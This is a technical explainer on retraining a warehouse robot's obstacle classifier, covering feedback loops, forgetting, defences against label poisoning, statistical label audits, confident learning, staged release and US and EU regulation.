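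A prediction can also change the outcome itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises when model θ is in use. Retraining then picks

θₜ₊₁ = the model with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under certain conditions.

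Suppose warehouse workers notice which parts of an aisle the robot avoids and start leaving things there. If the robot predicts that a share x of the aisle is blocked, the share that becomes blocked is 6% + 0.5x. A prediction of 6% leads to 9% of the aisle being blocked. The retrained model then predicts 9%, which leads to 10.5%, and with further retraining both the prediction and the blocked share settle at 12%. The prediction is then correct, but the aisle has twice as many obstacles as it would without the robot's influence. If workers reacted more strongly, so that the blocked share was 6% + 1.1x, the obstacles would increase until the aisle was full. A monitor would flag each step as a distribution shift, and retraining in response would continue the process.

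Acting on a correct prediction can also make it false, as when workers clear every obstacle a robot reports. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls this a self-defeating loop and distinguishes it from a self-fulfilling loop, in which acting on a prediction makes it true.

### Forgetting the old warehouse

A classifier retrained only on data from the second warehouse may get worse at the first. Retraining changes the same parameters that encode what the network learned at the first warehouse, and nothing in the new data penalises mistakes on patches from there. If hoses lie on the floor only at the first warehouse, the retrained network may start to miss them while its results at the second keep improving.

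The simplest protection is to keep the home labels in every round of training. The 1,000 home labels make up only 9% of the data when mixed with 10,000 new labels. Counting each home label ten times would give the two sites equal weight, but the network might then memorise the 60 home obstacles instead of learning what they have in common.

Mixing doesn't work when the sites' rules differ. At 30 cable covers per 1,000 patches, the combined data contain 30 covers labelled "free" and 300 labelled "blocked". A classifier given only the photograph will probably label them all "blocked", and the robot will make needless detours at home. The operator has to include the site in the classifier's input or keep a separate version for each site.

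Rare or faint patterns may be lost first when a model trains on its own labels. In Wu and colleagues' linear model, a feature that varies 25 times as much as the others keeps 79% of its signal after five rounds, while one that varies no more than the others keeps less than 2%. Real networks are more complicated, but this suggests keeping true labels for the rare obstacles in particular.

### Tampering

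People near a robot or software agent can influence its labels, often unintentionally, because they shape the inputs and outcomes it makes the labels from. For example, users who report unwanted newsletters as spam may teach a filter to block newsletters that others want. Deliberately corrupting the data a model learns from is called poisoning. Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody chooses the errors, so their results don't show that a model can withstand poisoning. Fifty wrong labels scattered over 10,000 patches hardly matter, but if all fifty were for a kind of obstacle with only 80 labels, most of that obstacle's labels would be wrong.

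The most relevant measurements come from models that adapt while in use, and the results differ. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found that a small share of poisoned inputs could significantly lower accuracy, though later training on clean inputs largely reversed the drop. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) assumed, more realistically, that the attacker has no access to other people's inputs, and found it much harder to cause errors on those inputs. Methods that update a slow-moving average of the network were especially resistant. Tent and a similar method were more vulnerable because they learn from every input without filtering. The risk therefore depends on both the attacker's access and the training method. Even reversible damage matters if a robot acts on wrong answers before accuracy recovers.

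The operator can reduce the risk by limiting who can supply labels, for instance by accepting them only from the company's own robots and named staff. The operator can also cap the number of labels accepted from each contributor. If one of 200 contributors sends 3,000 of 10,000 labels, a cap of 100 per contributor reduces that person's labels from 3,000 to 100. A cap does little against someone who controls many accounts, so it works best together with limits on sources.

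Waiting before adding new labels to the training data gives the operator time to notice a sudden change, compare the labels with an audit and remove those from a suspect source. The delay also keeps the old classifier in use for longer after a real shift, so the operator may prefer a shorter delay for labels from trusted staff.

The operator should also keep reference data that outsiders can't alter, such as the home photographs with the worker's original notes. One part of these data is used in training as the fixed share of true labels that limits drift. Testing each new model on a separate part, kept out of training, can reveal damage that the newly collected labels would hide. The reference data protect against wrong labels only for the kinds of patches they contain, so a trusted worker has to add examples from each new site.

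## Checking the labels and the retrained model before release

The operator has 10,000 labels from the second warehouse and doesn't yet know that 500 of them are wrong. Before training on them, the operator needs to estimate how many are wrong and find the groups of labels with the highest error rates.

### Recording where each label came from

The operator should store each label with its photograph, site, time and source, such as a bumper reading or a large model. If a model produced the label, the operator should also store the model's version, the prompt and the confidence score. If the operator later finds that the bumper's clock ran late for a week, they can withdraw that week's bumper labels and keep the rest.

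The operator also needs a written definition of each class to determine which labels are wrong. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) checked all 400,000 labels in a widely used collection of scanned documents from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. The collection's makers had never published definitions of its 16 categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own and revised them during two years of checking. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with error rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Of the documents wrongly labeled as letters, most of those they could relabel were memos.

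### What a random audit can show

For the audit, a computer picks labels at random and a worker inspects those patches without seeing the labels. If a share p of all labels is wrong, the probability that n checks find no mistakes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 299, this is 0.0495. So if 299 checks find no mistakes, the operator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. When an audit finds no mistakes, the 95% upper bound is approximately 3/n. The table shows exact bounds, including some for audits that find mistakes.

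| Random checks | Wrong labels found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 299 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 299 | 3 | 2.6% |

These bounds require every label to have the same chance of selection. Suppose the robot's software is confident about 8,000 of its labels, of which eight are wrong, and unsure about the other 2,000, of which 492 are wrong. If the worker checks 299 of the confident labels, he or she has a 74% chance of finding no mistakes. The operator might then conclude that fewer than 1% of all labels are wrong, when the true figure is 5%. The bound holds for the 8,000 confident labels, but the audit gives no information about the other 2,000.

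The worker's own mistakes weaken the bound too. If the worker overlooks one wrong label in five, 299 checks that find no wrong labels show only that fewer than 1.25% of the labels are wrong. Replacing the worker with another large model could be much worse, because two models often make the same mistakes.

Checking a random sample of labels can give a result close to that of a full check. In earlier work, Larson and colleagues checked 16,000 of the training documents and estimated that 9.8% had a wrong or ambiguous label, while the full check found 10.45%. The gap is larger than the sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline cases, and that some patterns of error become visible only across many documents.

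### Errors by source, class and site

A low average error rate can hide a group of very bad labels. If 600 of the 10,000 labels are "blocked", a random sample of 299 contains only about 18 of them, too few to rule out a high error rate in that class. The operator should draw a separate sample from each class and site that matters. If 59 checked labels from a group contain no mistakes, the upper bound on that group's error rate is 5%.

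Suppose the worker checks 100 labels from each of the three sources.

| Source | Labels | Wrong among 100 checked | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper | 5,000 | 3 | 150 |
| Repeated views | 2,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Large model | 3,000 | 5 | 150 |

The estimate is 500 wrong labels, or 5%, with a 95% interval of about ±2.4 points.

All three wrong labels from the bumper are for cable covers, and so are three of the ten wrong labels from repeated views. The large model labelled the covers correctly because its prompt included the site's rule. The operator can use the model to find the other covers and relabel them as blocked, which would correct about 210 labels.

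About 140 wrong labels from repeated views would remain. Deleting all the labels from repeated views would remove them, but the robot steered around many of the patches labeled this way, so the bumper produced no labels for them. Giving the labels from repeated views half the usual weight in training is a reasonable compromise. Because the operator used the audit to make these corrections, the corrected labels need a new random audit.

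### Finding suspect labels with confident learning

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) is a four-step method that uses a classifier's predictions to find labels that are probably wrong.

1. Split the data into, say, five parts. Train on four and predict the fifth, then rotate, so that no label influences its own prediction.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
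3. Count an example as mislabelled if its predicted probability for another class reaches that class's threshold. These counts give an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
4. Rank all examples by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. Flag the lowest-ranked ones, up to the estimated number of errors.

Suppose the threshold for "blocked" is 0.80. A patch labelled "free" that the classifier rates 85% likely to be blocked then counts as mislabelled. Its ranking score is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70, so it comes near the top of the list of suspected label errors.

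In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten well-known datasets and had five crowd workers review each flagged label, or a sample of the flagged labels where there were too many. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The share was 15% for MNIST's handwritten digits, where very few labels are wrong, and 90% for a collection of sound recordings. Nobody reviewed the labels that the method had not flagged, so the study does not show how many errors the method missed.

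Larson and Leach could measure this because people had checked every label. On the 40,000 test documents, between 40% and 57% of the flagged labels were wrong or doubtful, depending on the classifier. But the method found only 10% to 23% of all such labels. It estimated that 2% to 6% of labels were wrong, compared with 11.8% in the manual check. The method found the fewest when it used the most accurate classifier. The errors followed patterns, so a classifier trained on similar labels learned to repeat them with high confidence.

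The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, which is false for the cable covers. Before the operator corrects them, about 210 covers are labeled "free" and 90 "blocked". A classifier trained on these labels would rate a typical cover about 70% likely to be free, so the 90 correct labels would look more suspicious than the 210 wrong ones.

Confident learning is therefore useful for deciding which labels a worker should check first, but it can't replace the random audit. If it flagged 200 of the 10,000 labels and half of those were wrong, deleting all 200 would also remove 100 correct labels, probably for difficult patches. The share of wrong labels would fall only from 5% to 4.1%.

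Correcting labels can still improve accuracy considerably in a new environment. Larson and Leach trained 13 classifiers on the original labels and again on the corrected ones, then tested them on 1,002 documents from other sources. Accuracy averaged over the categories rose for every classifier, by 1.6 to 9.6 points.

### Comparing the old and new classifiers

The release test needs worker-labelled patches from both warehouses that were not used in training. Near-copies of test patches in the training data can make the test unreliable. In the document collection, 35% of the test documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. A robot takes many almost identical photographs, so the operator should reserve whole aisles or days for testing instead of splitting photographs at random.

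Wrong test labels can also favour the worse model. Northcutt and colleagues found that on mislabelled ImageNet photographs, large networks matched the wrong labels more often than small ones, but matched the corrected labels less often. Correcting the test set didn't change the models' overall ranking, but a small network would have beaten a larger one on the corrected labels if the share of mislabelled photographs had been six percentage points higher.

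Suppose the new classifier receives the site as an input, and the worker labels 1,000 test patches at each warehouse.

| | Home, old | Home, new | Second, old | Second, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacles | 6 | 12 | 36 | 10 |
| False flags | 47 | 41 | 64 | 45 |
| All mistakes | 53 | 53 | 100 | 55 |

At the second warehouse, the new classifier is clearly better, mostly because it flags the cable covers. At home, its error rate is unchanged, but it misses twice as many obstacles. At $100 per miss and $1 per false flag, the daily cost there would rise from $647 to $1,241.

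The rise from six misses to 12 could be chance. Suppose the new classifier misses seven obstacles that the old one caught, and catches one that the old one missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. But the home test, with only 60 obstacles, is too small to rule out a real decline, so the operator should test both classifiers on several hundred more obstacles, including hoses and other kinds found only at home.

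The operator should set the limits for release before seeing any results, with separate limits for each site, type of mistake and important kind of obstacle. Otherwise it is tempting to accept a bad result in one group because the average has improved.

### A trial without control, then a gradual release

In a shadow trial, the new and old classifiers process the same photographs, but only the old one controls the robot. To compare their accuracy, a worker needs to check only the patches on which they disagree, because where they agree, they are both right or both wrong. With two classes, exactly one classifier is right about each patch on which they disagree.

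Suppose they disagree on 900 of 10,000 patches. The worker checks 200 of these at random and finds that the new classifier is right on 150. The reduction in the error rate is

(150 − 50)/200 × 9% = 4.5 points

with a 95% interval of about ±1.1 points. Getting the same precision from randomly chosen patches would take about 2,900 checks. However, this comparison doesn't measure the error rate itself, and it can't reveal mistakes that both classifiers make.

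The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering similar trials for medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper for confirming that a device works range from tests on past patient data, through shadow deployment, to a prospective clinical study. The FDA's paper is a request for comments and imposes no requirements.

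A shadow trial can't show what happens once the new classifier chooses the route. The robot will then photograph different patches, and people may react differently to it. The operator can start with one robot moving slowly in one aisle, then add robots and aisles in stages.

A few days without a collision are weak evidence of safety. At home, the old classifier missed six obstacles a day and one miss in 20 led to a collision, so there were 0.3 collisions a day. Ten days without a collision at the same number of patches would show with 95% confidence only that the new rate is below 0.3 a day. The operator therefore also needs to keep auditing missed obstacles, which are 20 times as common as collisions.

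The operator has to keep the old classifier, together with its confidence thresholds, image-processing software and monitor settings, in case the new one has to be withdrawn. The operator should also decide in advance what result will trigger the switch back, and practise making it. At the second warehouse, the old classifier is wrong on 10% of patches, so going back to it is safe only if the robot also slows down or stops. The operator must recheck labels collected while the faulty classifier was in control before anyone trains on them.

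### When retraining is worth its cost

Retraining takes labels, computing and testing, and each release can introduce new mistakes. *When to retrain a machine learning model*, by Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), weighs these costs against the cost of keeping an outdated model. If e is the cost of a mistake, N the number of predictions per period and c the cost of retraining once, the total cost over T periods is

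eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period), where α = c/(eN)

Suppose the robot classifies 1,000 patches a day, a mistake costs $10 on average, and retraining costs $9,000. Then α is 0.9. Lowering the error rate from 10% to 5.5% saves $450 a day, so retraining pays for itself after 20 days and would lose money if the robot were due to leave in two weeks.

For gradual changes, Regol and colleagues prove that the best number of retrainings is at most

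T − √(α/L)

where L is the largest difference in error rate, on any period's data, between models trained in consecutive periods. If one more day of data changes the error rate by at most 0.1 points, √(0.9/0.001) is 30, so retraining can't pay within 30 days. An abrupt move to another building makes L large, and the bound then rules out very little.

Their method uses the records of earlier models to forecast the error rates of the current model and of future retrained ones. It retrains if a pessimistic estimate of the total cost, the 95th percentile, is lower with retraining than without. The table compares it with two other methods on electricity price data, with costs in units of eN. CARA is an earlier method that also considers costs.

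| | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain after a shift alarm | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Forecasting | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

The shift alarm triggered the same number of retrainings regardless of their cost, which was too few when retraining was cheap and too many when it was expensive.

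Forecasting had the lowest average cost on six of the seven datasets, though some of the differences were tiny. In the main experiments, it learned the pattern from seven earlier periods of data. An operator who has just moved to a second warehouse has no such history there, so it is better to start with a simple calculation of when the benefit of retraining would exceed its cost.

### Rules for medical devices in the United States

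Medical device manufacturers in the United States generally need to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. They can avoid repeated applications with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the FDA issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025.

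A plan has three parts. The first describes the planned changes, the second explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them and what results they must achieve, and the third assesses their benefits and risks. According to *Guidance Breakdown*, a summary by the consultancy The FDA Group, the plan should specify what triggers retraining, whether updates are automatic or manual, and whether they are the same at every site.

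If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can make the listed changes without another application. Under the December 2024 text, the FDA would treat a failure to meet the plan's performance criteria as a possible deviation from the plan. A deviation would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", so the manufacturer may not sell it and the agency can seize it. Although the guidance is not binding, the law bans the sale of such devices.

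These plans don't allow a device to keep learning without limit while in use. An FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had authorised change plans but no adaptive AI devices, according to Healthcare Dive.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to mitigate any such feedback loops. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime.

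Like the FDA, the EU allows for planned changes. Under Article 43, if the provider of a continuously learning system specifies a change at the system's first conformity assessment, that change doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment.

In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amendment postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The monitoring duty in Article 72 isn't explicitly postponed, but the rules that define high-risk systems are, so the duty probably has little practical effect before those dates. The European Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

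Systems of a type and model already on the market before the relevant date generally don't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. The provider then has to comply in full. It is unclear whether retraining on data from a new site would count as a significant change.

The amendment treats robots differently because it moves machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements, including monitoring after sale, to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They would cover the warehouse robot's classifier if it counts as a safety component, which it probably does, since a missed obstacle could injure someone.
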